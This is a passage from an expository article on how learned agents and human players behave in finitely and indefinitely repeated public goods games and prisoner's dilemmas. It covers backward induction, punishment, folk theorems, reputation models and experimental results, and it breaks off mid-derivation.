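# Learned agents in repeated public goods games: contribution norms, punishment and the last round

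## The repeated public goods game and the agents that play it

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot without seeing what the others do. The experimenter multiplies the tokens in the pot and divides them equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Everyone earns more if all contribute than if nobody does, but each member individually earns more by keeping their tokens. A situation with this structure is called a social dilemma, and taking a share of the pot while putting in little or nothing is called free-riding. Economists use the game as a laboratory model of paying taxes, working in a team or limiting climate change.

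Researchers have since studied the game with learned agents as players, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The case of most theoretical interest is a game in which every player knows the number of rounds in advance. People contribute in such games, at least for a while, and so do many learned agents, although standard theory predicts that selfish players will contribute nothing in any round.

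### Payoffs

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, and their numbers have become a common standard. Four players stay together for ten rounds. Each gets 20 tokens a round, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. That 0.4 is the marginal per-capita return, written m. If g₁ to g₄ are the four contributions, player i earns in one round:

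payoff of player i = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

When all four players contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. When nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free-rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the contributors earn 24 each.

| Others who contribute all 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from keeping 20 |
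|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Keeping the tokens pays 12 more in every row because each contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns only 0.4, a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole receives 1.6 per contributed token. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) gives the general condition for n players: the game is a dilemma whenever m is below 1 and n times m is above 1.

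### Equilibria and horizons

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This stage game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which every player keeps all their tokens. Each player then earns 12 tokens less than if everyone had contributed fully.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated play lets a player reward or punish earlier moves and so encourage later cooperation. A strategy in a repeated game is a plan for every possible history of play, and some plans include threats. Nash equilibrium is too weak a requirement for these games because it allows threats that no player would want to carry out.

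The optional punishment stage shows the problem. In the version of Herrmann and colleagues, players first see the contributions, and each may then assign up to ten points to any other player. A point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. Take a single round in which every player plans to contribute 20 and to assign two points to anyone who gives less. A free-rider would gain at most 12 tokens and lose 18, so full contribution is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose somebody free-rides anyway. The contributions are already in, and each punisher would save 2 tokens by letting the matter drop. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one from which no player gains by deviating at any point of the game, including points that the plan was meant to prevent, and the threat fails that test. For selfish, rational players who know each other to be so, Fehr and Gächter derive the same prediction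 with and without the punishment stage: no contributions and no punishment in any of the ten rounds. (Real people do punish, and in many places they contribute more when they can.)

The prediction depends on the horizon. With a known horizon, players know from the start which round is the last. Selfish players withhold in round ten, the last round, because nothing they do there can affect a later round. Backward induction, which solves the game from its last round to its first, predicts that they also withhold in every earlier round.

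With an indefinite horizon, the game continues after each round with a stated probability p, so no round is known to be the last. Suppose every player contributes 20 tokens until someone lapses, and nothing in any round after that. A player who lapses gains 12 tokens once (44 instead of 32) and loses 12 in every later round (20 instead of 32). The expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p), so a player does at least as well by contributing as by lapsing whenever p is at least one half. The threat to stop contributing is credible because universal withholding is an equilibrium of the stage game. A game with p = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average, the same as the standard game, but full cooperation is a subgame-perfect equilibrium only in the indefinite game. The indefinite game also has many other equilibria, including one in which nobody ever contributes.

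### The prisoner's dilemma and the commons

Much of the evidence on learned agents comes from two related games. The prisoner's dilemma has two players and two actions, cooperate or defect. A public goods game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when two players must each contribute all or nothing, provided that m is raised. At m = 0.4, each token contributed would return only 0.8 tokens to the pair, so contributing would leave them worse off overall. At m = 0.75, the payoffs have the ranking that defines the prisoner's dilemma: two contributors earn 30 each, two withholders earn 20 each, and when only one player contributes, that player earns 15 and the other earns 35.

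Experimenters often give the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Defecting therefore gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while in the public goods game the gain does not depend on what the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the prisoner's dilemma to early 1950, when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row.

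The bigger difference is that a player in a group can't retaliate against a defector alone by withholding contributions, as a player in a two-player game can. In a group of four, withholding hurts the two innocent members as much as the defector, which is one reason experimenters add a punishment stage where players can target individuals.

In common-pool games, the resource already exists, a fishery for example, and each player decides how much to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats public goods as a problem of contribution and common pools as a problem of constraint. The standard public goods game can be rewritten as a common-pool game, without changing any payoff, by starting with 80 tokens in the pot and letting each player take out up to 20. But most common-pool games differ in more than framing. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) argue in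 *The Role of Rivalry* that the fundamental difference is the degree of rivalry. A fish that one boat lands is gone for the other boats, whereas a token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player however many others benefit from it. If the stock regrows between rounds, early overfishing also leaves less for later rounds, so the rounds are no longer copies of one stage game. Results from common-pool games are therefore a better guide to restraint in general than to behaviour in a last round.

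### What people do without punishment

People start by contributing about half of their endowment and give less as the game goes on. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, but 73 percent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round. In Fehr and Gächter's own sessions without punishment, contributions in groups that stayed together averaged 7.5 tokens over ten rounds and 3.2 in the last. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, contributions averaged 3.7 tokens over the ten rounds and 1.9 in the last. Keeping groups together roughly doubled average contributions, but they still declined.

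Herrmann and colleagues found average contributions ranging from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, with a decline almost everywhere. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses their data from St. Gallen, Switzerland, as the human benchmark for language models, and puts the decline there at 0.91 tokens a round. St. Gallen averaged 10.1 tokens, and a straight line with that slope and average would run from about 14 tokens in round one to about 6 in round ten. Contributions there were high and fell steeply, so an agent that does not match the St. Gallen slope could still be closer to people elsewhere.

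The best-supported explanation for why contributions fall is conditional cooperation, the tendency to contribute more when others contribute more. A 1988 experiment by James Andreoni cast doubt on another explanation, that players slowly work out the selfish solution. When he restarted the game, cooperation came back, which should not happen if people had simply learned to free-ride.

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) studied how the contributions of 140 students in Zurich depended on what others gave. Each participant filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution of the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens, and their answers could affect how much money they earned. Based on these tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free-riders, who gave nothing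 regardless of what the others gave. Another 12 percent raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10 percent fitted no pattern. The same people also played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and guessed each time what the others would give. Contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens a round.

The crucial detail is that most conditional cooperators match the others imperfectly. Averaged over everyone, the tables come to this:

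own contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × average contribution of the others

If such a group starts at 8 tokens and each player expects the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions fall to 4.4 tokens in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. Real contributions fall more slowly because people revise their expectations only part of the way towards what they have just seen. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated this partial updating using each participant's own table, and the results closely matched the observed decline. When they instead simulated players who matched the others exactly, contributions stayed near 8. Contributions can decline without free-riders, who only speed up the decline. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications of the table method, with more than 7,000 individual observations, and conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern.

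The Zurich players' groups dissolved after every round, so they had almost no shared future to protect, yet their contributions still fell. A downward slope in learned agents' contributions is therefore weak evidence of backward induction on its own. A sudden drop in the round that the players know is the last, after steady contributions, is much better evidence.

### Two kinds of learned agent

One kind of agent is a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A policy is a function that takes in what the agent observes, such as the contributions in earlier rounds, and gives a probability for each possible action. At first it plays roughly at random. The agent then plays the game repeatedly, with its token earnings as the reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to higher reward more likely. "Learned" here means that the payoffs of this game have shaped the agent's behaviour.

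The choice of training partners matters a great deal because the policy adapts to them, whether they are copies of itself (self-play) or other agents. It matters just as much whether the policy can tell rounds apart, with something such as a round counter among its inputs or a memory that lets it count, because otherwise it can't treat round ten differently from round nine.

The amount of experience also matters. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) included a very simple reinforcement learner of the Roth–Erev type, which picks actions more often the more they have earned. Its contributions fell by only 3 percent of the endowment over a ten-round public goods game. Ten rounds is very little practice for an agent that starts untrained, and modern policies are usually trained for several orders of magnitude longer.

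Language models are the other kind of learned agent. A developer trains a large network to predict text and then usually tunes it to follow instructions. In the game, an experimenter writes the rules and the results so far into a prompt, and the model replies with a number. Winning or losing tokens changes only the figures in the prompt, not the network, so "learned" here refers to training that took place before the game. The training text may well include published accounts of public goods experiments, so a model can produce a human-looking contribution by recalling their results without reasoning about the game. The two kinds can overlap, since a developer can train a language model further on the rewards of a game.

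Teo ran the standard game with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models, under 360 combinations of settings. Instruction tuning affected the opening contribution more than any other setting did, with tuned models contributing more than models trained only to predict text. Average contributions then rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, whereas human players' contributions decline.

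Bin Tareaf found much the same across several model families. In round one, 8 of 11 models contributed within 10 percentage points of the human benchmark, which was 50 percent of the endowment. In round ten, none matched people, and 7 of the 11 contributed more than they had in round one. In the same set-up, a short script imitating a human conditional cooperator fell from 48 percent of the endowment to 7 percent. All the language models in both studies were small, with at most about 32 billion parameters, and far less capable than the strongest systems of 2026, so their flat contributions may not carry over to those systems. The results still show that a human-like contribution in the first round is a poor guide to behavior in the next nine.

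### Four views

Researchers hold four main views of what learned agents will do when they know how many rounds there are. The first, which is closest to standard theory, is that cooperation will break down, because a capable agent will withhold in the last round, foresee that the others will too, and so withhold earlier and earlier. The second is that cooperation can survive a known end, since an agent that is unsure whether its partners are selfish may do well to keep contributing until late in the game. The third is that agents take little notice of the number of rounds, and what looks like strategy is mostly habit carried over from training text and tuning. The fourth is that the learning method decides the outcome, so the same game with the same number of rounds will produce contributors or free-riders depending on whom an agent trained with and whether its training took account of how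 the others learn.

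## The view that a known last round undoes cooperation

According to the view closest to standard theory, selfish players who know that round ten is the last will contribute nothing in any round. If learned agents are selfish, they should come closer to this as they reason better or train longer.

### Backward induction in the ten-round game

Suppose four players have each contributed all 20 tokens in each of nine rounds and are about to play the tenth and last. As in any single round, a player earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them, and the others have no later round in which to retaliate. A selfish player therefore keeps the tokens, whatever happened in the earlier rounds.

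In round nine, then, each player knows they will earn exactly 20 tokens in round ten, whatever happens now. Only the round-nine payoff depends on their choice, and withholding pays 12 more, as in the single-round game. So everyone withholds in round nine. The same reasoning applies in round eight, with 40 tokens to come, and in each earlier round back to the first, with 180 to come. Each player finishes with 200 tokens, although each would have earned 320 if everyone had contributed fully throughout.

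A punishment stage doesn't change this. As in a single round, a selfish player won't pay to punish once the contributions are in, so a free-rider in round ten expects no punishment. A selfish player would punish in round nine only to raise contributions in round ten, but those will be zero anyway. So nobody punishes in round nine either, and the same reasoning removes the threat of punishment from every earlier round.

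This result holds at any price of punishment above zero. Fehr and Gächter charged from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten, and each point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in that round. Ten points would remove all of a free-rider's income for the round, but selfish players would still assign none.

### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on four assumptions:

- **Selfish payoffs.** Each player cares only about their own tokens.
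- **A single equilibrium in the stage game.** If one round had two equilibria, one better for everybody, players could end on the good one as a reward for earlier cooperation, and some theorems use this to support cooperation in finite games. (With a punishment stage, one round has several Nash equilibria but only one that is subgame-perfect.)
- **A known end.** Every player knows which round is the last.
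- **Common knowledge of rationality.** Every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that the others know it, and so on.

A player needs only to be selfish and to know that the game is about to end to withhold in round ten, because withholding is better whatever the others do. In round nine, a player also has to know that the other three will withhold in round ten. In round eight, a player has to know that the others know this about each other, and by round one the argument requires nine nested levels of knowledge. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Lindgren and Verendel, 2013) cites Robert Aumann's proof that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games with a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium.

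Last-round defection and unravelling are therefore separate predictions, and unravelling requires far more of the agents. An agent that gives 20 tokens a round for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth has kept count of the rounds and acted selfishly in the last one, but we can't tell from this what it expects the others to do.

Among people, the argument can fail at its first step, the prediction that no one contributes in the last round. When Fehr and Gächter kept groups together and allowed punishment, 82.5 percent of participants contributed all 20 tokens in the final round. Some of them must have been willing to punish at a loss, and a selfish player who expects that has good reason to contribute.

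### The objection from unexpected contributions

The induction works only if rationality remains common knowledge even after players see evidence against it. Suppose a player follows the argument and withholds in round one, then sees another member contribute all 20 tokens, which a rational, selfish player would not do. The first player must still expect this person to act rationally and selfishly for the remaining nine rounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, among others, with pointing out how unrealistic this is. Even if both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma have cooperated for many rounds without a defection, the argument requires each to expect the other to defect.

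Worse, a player could exploit the confusion by contributing early. If this makes the others doubt that the player is selfish, and their doubt leads them to contribute, the player may end up better off. But then a rational player should not always withhold, which contradicts the argument's conclusion. Some philosophers infer that its assumptions are inconsistent or self-defeating.

A defender of backward induction can reply that the stray contribution was a slip and doesn't predict what the player will do next. That is reasonable after one contribution but much less so after five in a row. The objection to backward induction seems sound against the claim that rational players must withhold from the start. It doesn't apply to round ten, where a selfish player does best to withhold whatever the others are like.

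### Unravelling without reasoning

Cooperation could unravel through trial and error over many games, without players having to think nine steps ahead. Suppose each player contributes until a chosen round, or until someone else withholds, and then withholds for the rest of the game. If all four plan to contribute to the end, each earns 320 tokens. A player who withholds only in round ten earns 332, but once the others copy this, everyone earns 308. The best plan is then to withhold from round nine, which earns 320 while the others still wait until round ten. Once they copy that too, everyone earns 296. At each step, the first player to switch gains 12 tokens, but after everyone has followed, each player earns 12 fewer than before the step. The process stops only when all four withhold from round one and earn 200 each.

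The game theorist Ken Binmore calls a process "eductive" if the players reason their way to an equilibrium and "evolutive" if selection moves a population to one. The evolutive process is highly relevant to reinforcement learning, because a policy in training adjusts to what has earned reward and doesn't have to reason about what its partners know.

Cooperation is less certain to unravel this way than the arithmetic suggests. Lindgren and Verendel modelled a large population playing the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which strategies that score well become more common and a few players switch strategy at random. They proved that universal defection is stable if the population contains only threshold strategies and random switching is rare enough.

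They then added two kinds of player. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds even if their partner starts by defecting. "Followers" defect in the first round but begin to cooperate if their partner cooperated. Eliminating inferior strategies one at a time still leaves only defection, but for a large range of payoffs the population cycled and never settled there. Followers do as well as pure defectors when nobody cooperates, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once there are enough Followers, Convincers have an advantage, and cooperation returns until players with earlier thresholds exploit it again.

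In the simulations in Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cooperation eventually died out, which is closer to the standard prediction, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Whether cooperation unravels completely seems to depend on which strategies are available.

### When no round is known to be the last

Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it does not apply when the horizon is indefinite. For the rule "contribute until anyone withholds, then never again", the standard game's threshold of one half is a special case of a general condition on the continuation probability p.

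Let n players each have an endowment of E tokens. If everyone contributes fully, each earns mnE in a round. A player who withholds while the others contribute earns E + m(n − 1)E. The difference is the gain from lapsing:

gain now = E(1 − m)

After that nobody contributes, and each player earns E in a round instead of mnE:

loss in each later round = E(mn − 1)

With p/(1 − p) later rounds expected, lapsing does not pay if

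1 − m ≤ (mn − 1) × p/(1 − p)

which rearranges to

p ≥ (1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

With four players, lowering m from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the threshold for the continuation probability from 0.5 to about 0.78. The threshold approaches 1 as m approaches 1/n, where contributing no longer benefits even the group. The known ten-round game has a continuation probability of 1 after each of the first nine rounds and 0 after the tenth, and that zero is enough to undo cooperation in all ten rounds.

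The folk theorem generalises this result. James Friedman proved in 1971 that if players are likely enough to meet again, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can support any achievable average payoffs that give every player more than an equilibrium of the stage game does. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended this to any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, with a technical condition for three or more players. In the plain public goods game both thresholds are 20 tokens, because a player can always keep the endowment and the others can always contribute nothing. With a punishment stage the others can push a player below 20, so an equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than if nobody had contributed.

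"Any achievable payoffs" includes very unequal ones. Suppose three players contribute everything in every round while the fourth contributes nothing, and all contributions stop for good if one of the three ever withholds. The contributors earn 24 tokens a round and the free-rider earns 44. A contributor who withholds gains 12 tokens once and loses 4 in every later round, so this is an equilibrium whenever p is at least 0.75. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, however likely the game is to continue.

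Cooperation is therefore possible under an indefinite horizon, but the theory doesn't predict it. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out almost no observable behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Almost no pattern in ten rounds of play by learned agents could then contradict the theory, so a game with a known last round tests it much more strictly.

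### Finite and indefinite games of equal length

People usually cooperate more in longer games, so Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared finite and indefinite games with the same expected length. 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played prisoner's dilemmas. Half of the sessions used games of exactly one, two or four rounds. In the others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on, with continuation probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 3/4, which also give one, two and four rounds on average. Students never met the same partner in two games. The table shows the percentage who cooperated in the longest games, leaving out the first three games of each kind, when people were still learning the rules.

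| Round | Exactly four rounds | Continuation probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 34.6 |

The cooperation rate in the last round of the finite game was 10.6 percent, almost the same as the 10.3 percent in single-round games, so nearly all the cooperation that depended on future rounds had disappeared by then. The gap in round one is smaller but still significant, so some people took the coming end into account from the start. A third of the students cooperated in round one, although the theory predicts that nobody will cooperate in this game.

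Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs to test the threshold. At a continuation probability of one half, a pair can expect one more round on average. In one version, a player who defected on a cooperator gained 35 points immediately and lost 30 in each later round, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. In the other, the immediate gain was 25 points and the later loss was still 30, so cooperation was an equilibrium. Both players cooperated in 3.2 percent of rounds in the first version and 18.8 percent in the second. That is a large effect for a small change in payoffs, although 18.8 percent is still far below the full cooperation that was possible.

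The gap between the four-round and indefinite games widened with experience. Cooperation in the four-round games fell from 31.6 percent in students' first game to 20.8 percent in their tenth, while in the indefinite games with the same expected length it rose from 40.4 to 45.8 percent. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave people much more practice, between 23 and 77 indefinite games each. Cooperation fell to low levels wherever it could not be an equilibrium.

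### Do first defections move earlier?

If cooperation unravels through experience, people who play the same finite game many times should defect earlier and earlier. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 ten-round games with changing partners. The students wrote down their reasons, so the experimenters could often tell when a player had meant to defect, even if the partner defected first.

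The students first learned to cooperate, and then learned to defect earlier. In the third game, only 6 of 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then defected until the end. By the thirteenth game, 16 pairs did. From then on, the round in which students planned to first defect moved earlier, from an average of 9.2 in game 13 to 7.4 in game 25, counting those who never meant to defect as round 11. It moved earlier in all six groups but at very different speeds, and the group averages in the last game ranged from 5.5 to 9.0. Three students never planned to defect, as a matter of principle.

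At that average pace, first defections would reach round one after about 43 more games. Selten and Stoecker doubted that the trend could be extrapolated like this, and their learning model shows why. In the model, a player whose partner defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A player who defected in the same round as the partner may also do this, though it is usually less likely. A player who defected first may plan to defect one round later, since the partner might have cooperated for longer.

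In a very large population of identical players, the outcome depends on the balance of these tendencies and can change abruptly. Suppose players move their defection earlier with probability 0.1 after a simultaneous defection and later with probability 0.4 after defecting first. If they move it earlier with probability 0.264 after a partner defects first, almost everyone ends up defecting in rounds eight to ten. If that probability is 0.265, almost everyone ends up defecting in rounds one to three. In small groups the model always leads to full defection eventually, but this may take a very long time, and a few moves in the "wrong" direction could prevent it.

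Later experiments seemed to contradict each other, with first defections moving earlier in some and later in others. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed the data from five of them and ran a new one. They found that two kinds of learning have opposite effects. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and with practice they settle on threshold strategies, which removes many early defections. But the threshold also moves earlier in the game. The average first defection can therefore move either way, depending on which process is faster.

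In the new experiment, students at New York University played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "easy" version, a lone defector earned 63 and a lone cooperator 22, and in the "difficult" version they earned 87 and 5. Embrey and colleagues summarised how attractive cooperation was in each game with a single number. Imagine that a partner either always defects or cooperates until someone defects. The number is the probability of meeting the cooperative type at which cooperating in the same way pays exactly as well as always defecting:

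break-even probability = ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g)

H is the number of rounds. A player gains g by defecting on a cooperator and loses ℓ by cooperating with a defector, both measured in units of the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The other columns give percentages of players who cooperated.

| Game | Break-even probability | Round one, games 1–15 | Round one, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
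|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 3.2 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 4.0 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49.0 | 45.2 | 3.8 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 79.7 | 88.2 | 3.0 |

Nearly all experienced players defected in the last round in all four games. In the easy eight-round game, however, first-round cooperation rose with experience to 88 percent. Even in that game, among pairs that got past round one, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played.

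The two middle rows are a problem for a popular explanation of why people cooperate in long finite games, that they can't reason back through so many rounds. The difficult eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward induction as the easy four-round game. But Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that both games had the same break-even probability, and round-one cooperation did not differ significantly between them. Longer games seem to bring more cooperation because there is more to gain from it. If so, a better reasoner would not necessarily defect earlier, as long as it thought its partners might cooperate. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found that human players' stated beliefs about their partner's next move were generally accurate, and that players expected finite and indefinite games to develop differently.

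To look beyond 30 games, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated up to 1,000 games. Cooperation soon fell below 10 percent in three of the four versions. In the easy eight-round game, round-one cooperation could stay above 80 percent after long experience, although it was still slowly declining. When the researchers gave the same simulated learners the difficult payoffs, overall cooperation dropped below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. The payoffs therefore had the largest effect on how fast cooperation unravelled, and it is not known whether cooperation ever unravels completely when the payoffs are favourable.

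All of these experiments on first defections used pairs, in which a player can respond directly to a defector. Few experimenters have had people play a finite public goods game repeatedly with new groups, so how fast cooperation unravels in groups of four is much less certain.

Reinforcement-learning policies can supply some of the missing experience, because they can play many thousands of times as many games as these students did. If unravelling is merely slow, policies that train on their own earnings and can tell which round they are in should first withhold contributions in round ten and then, as training continues, in earlier and earlier rounds. A language model that is given the game in a prompt doesn't get this practice. It would have to reach the same result by reasoning and expect the other players to reason the same way.

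## The view that cooperation can survive a known end

Backward induction leads selfish players to withhold in every round only if all of its assumptions hold. Game theorists have found several ways to relax a single assumption so that players can contribute in most rounds of a finite game, and sometimes in all of them.

Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, unify most of these results by splitting a repeated game into a long main part and a short end-game. They prove that cooperation can last through the main part if players still have enough to lose in the end-game. In the plain public goods game, selfish players have nothing to lose in the end-game, because each expects 20 tokens in the last round whatever happened earlier.

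### Games with more than one equilibrium

Suppose four players play one public goods round and then a coordination round, in which each chooses A or B. In the coordination round, each player earns 20 tokens if all four choose A, 5 if all four choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both Nash equilibria, because a player who switches alone earns nothing.

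The players can now plan to contribute everything and then choose A, or B if anybody withheld. A contributor earns 32 + 20 = 52 tokens and a withholder earns 44 + 5 = 49. Withholding gains 12 now and loses 15 later, so selfish players contribute. The threat is credible because B is the best reply for a player who expects the others to choose B.

The same coordination round can sustain contributions through a hundred public goods rounds before it. If players also stop contributing after someone withholds, a player who withholds early loses 12 tokens in each remaining public goods round, plus the 15 at the end.

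Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a general version for players who repeat a single game. If each player has a better and a worse equilibrium in the stage game, a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria with average payoffs close to almost anything the folk theorem allows. The players reserve a fixed number of rounds at the end for rewards and punishments, whose effect on the average shrinks as the game gets longer.

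This theorem cannot support cooperation in the plain public goods game, because the game's only equilibrium is for everyone to withhold. Players have no other equilibrium to use as a reward or a threat. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, proved that players in such a game earn only their single-round equilibrium payoff, however long the game and however patient they are. In the public goods game, that payoff is 20 tokens a round.

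Smith also showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs from the start. In a three-player example where only one player has them, the threat of the worse payoff can make that player take actions in earlier rounds that lower their own payoff. Those actions change what a second player can earn, so the group can threaten the second player too. The group can then influence the third player in the same way. The game must last at least 5 rounds for the group to influence the second player and at least 19 for it to influence the third.

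Cooperation can depend more on what players stand to lose near the end than on whether there is a last round. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma with no last round, in which the continuation probability starts near 1 and falls towards one half. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives 0. If a lone defector gets 5, nobody cooperates in equilibrium, even in the early rounds when the game is almost certain to continue. Late in the game, a defector gains 3 points and can expect to lose only about one more round of cooperation, worth 2. If a lone defector gets 4, the gain is no larger than the expected loss, and cooperation is possible throughout.

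Rewarding contributors with a good equilibrium can fail because, after somebody withholds, all four players would earn more by forgiving the lapse and choosing A. If they can talk before the coordination round, they may well do so, and a player who foresees this can withhold without expecting to be punished. The mechanism also requires a second equilibrium, which some real public goods have, such as a bridge that gets built only if contributions reach a target.

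### A reputation for reciprocating

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, kept the single equilibrium but dropped the assumption that rationality is common knowledge. In their model, one player, Column, thinks there is a small probability that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Otherwise, Row is rational and selfish.

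The payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, a for a lone defector and b for a lone cooperator. On this scale, the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 give a = 2 and b = −0.5. Suppose n rounds remain and Column still assigns probability q to Row playing tit-for-tat. The argument compares what a selfish Row can earn by defecting with what it can earn by imitating tit-for-tat.

If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column knows that Row is selfish. Both then defect for the rest of the game, so Row earns at most *a* in total from that point.

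If Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat, it does much better in a long game. Column can secure at least qn + b by cooperating until Row defects and defecting from then on, because this earns 1 in every round against tit-for-tat and costs at most one bad round against a selfish Row. A similar bound holds if Column has just defected. A player of tit-for-tat never falls more than a − b behind its partner, so Row can expect almost as much as Column. Putting these bounds together, Row does better by cooperating whenever

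n > (2a − 4b)/q + 2

With the usual payoffs this is 6/q + 2. If q, the probability Column puts on tit-for-tat, is 10 percent, a selfish Row imitates tit-for-tat until at most 62 rounds remain. If q is 1 percent, the figure is 602.

The total number of rounds does not appear in the formula. Row's gain from defecting is fixed, while a reputation is worth more when more rounds remain. A selfish Row plays exactly like tit-for-tat until the final rounds, so until then Column learns nothing from Row's moves and q does not change.

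Column might still defect early, but each defection provokes one in return and loses Column points. Kreps and colleagues use this loss to derive an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. With a 10 percent probability that Row is committed to tit for tat and the usual payoffs, the limit is about 330 rounds, whether the game lasts a thousand rounds or a million. If the players also avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both than another, they cooperate in every round until about 63 remain.

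These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, although Column should then defect only in the last round. Cooperation in short games may therefore need much less doubt than the formula suggests. By Embrey and colleagues' measure, the break-even probability in a ten-round game with the usual payoffs is only about 6 percent.

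Kreps and colleagues also found that cooperation is possible even when both players know Row is selfish. If Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling Column, and Column pretends to be fooled because this earns a higher payoff than exposing Row. Adding another layer of uncertainty has the same effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible in a Nash equilibrium. Privately telling each of four agents that the game has ten rounds therefore doesn't quite meet the conditions for backward induction, because none of them knows what the others were told.

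The result depends on what kind of partner the players suspect they might face. If Column suspects that Row plays tit-for-tat, every equilibrium of a long game has substantial cooperation. If instead each player suspects that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they cooperate until the last few rounds in one equilibrium, but other equilibria have no lasting cooperation. In this second case the doubt must be on both sides, because if both know that Row gets no such enjoyment, they defect throughout, whatever Row suspects about Column.

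### Reputation in larger groups

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended the idea to any number of players in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In their model, each player has a small probability of being "crazy", which in a public goods game could mean contributing everything until someone contributes less, and nothing after that. They prove that if the game is long enough, selfish players will imitate this type until near the end.

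In the standard game, take a selfish player with v rounds left and no lapses so far. Withholding earns at most 44 now and 20 in each later round. If all three of the others are committed contributors, which has probability ε³, contributing earns 32 in every round. Otherwise, the worst that can happen is to contribute alone, earning 8, and then to earn 20 in each later round. Contributing is sure to be at least as good when

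v ≥ 3/ε³ − 1

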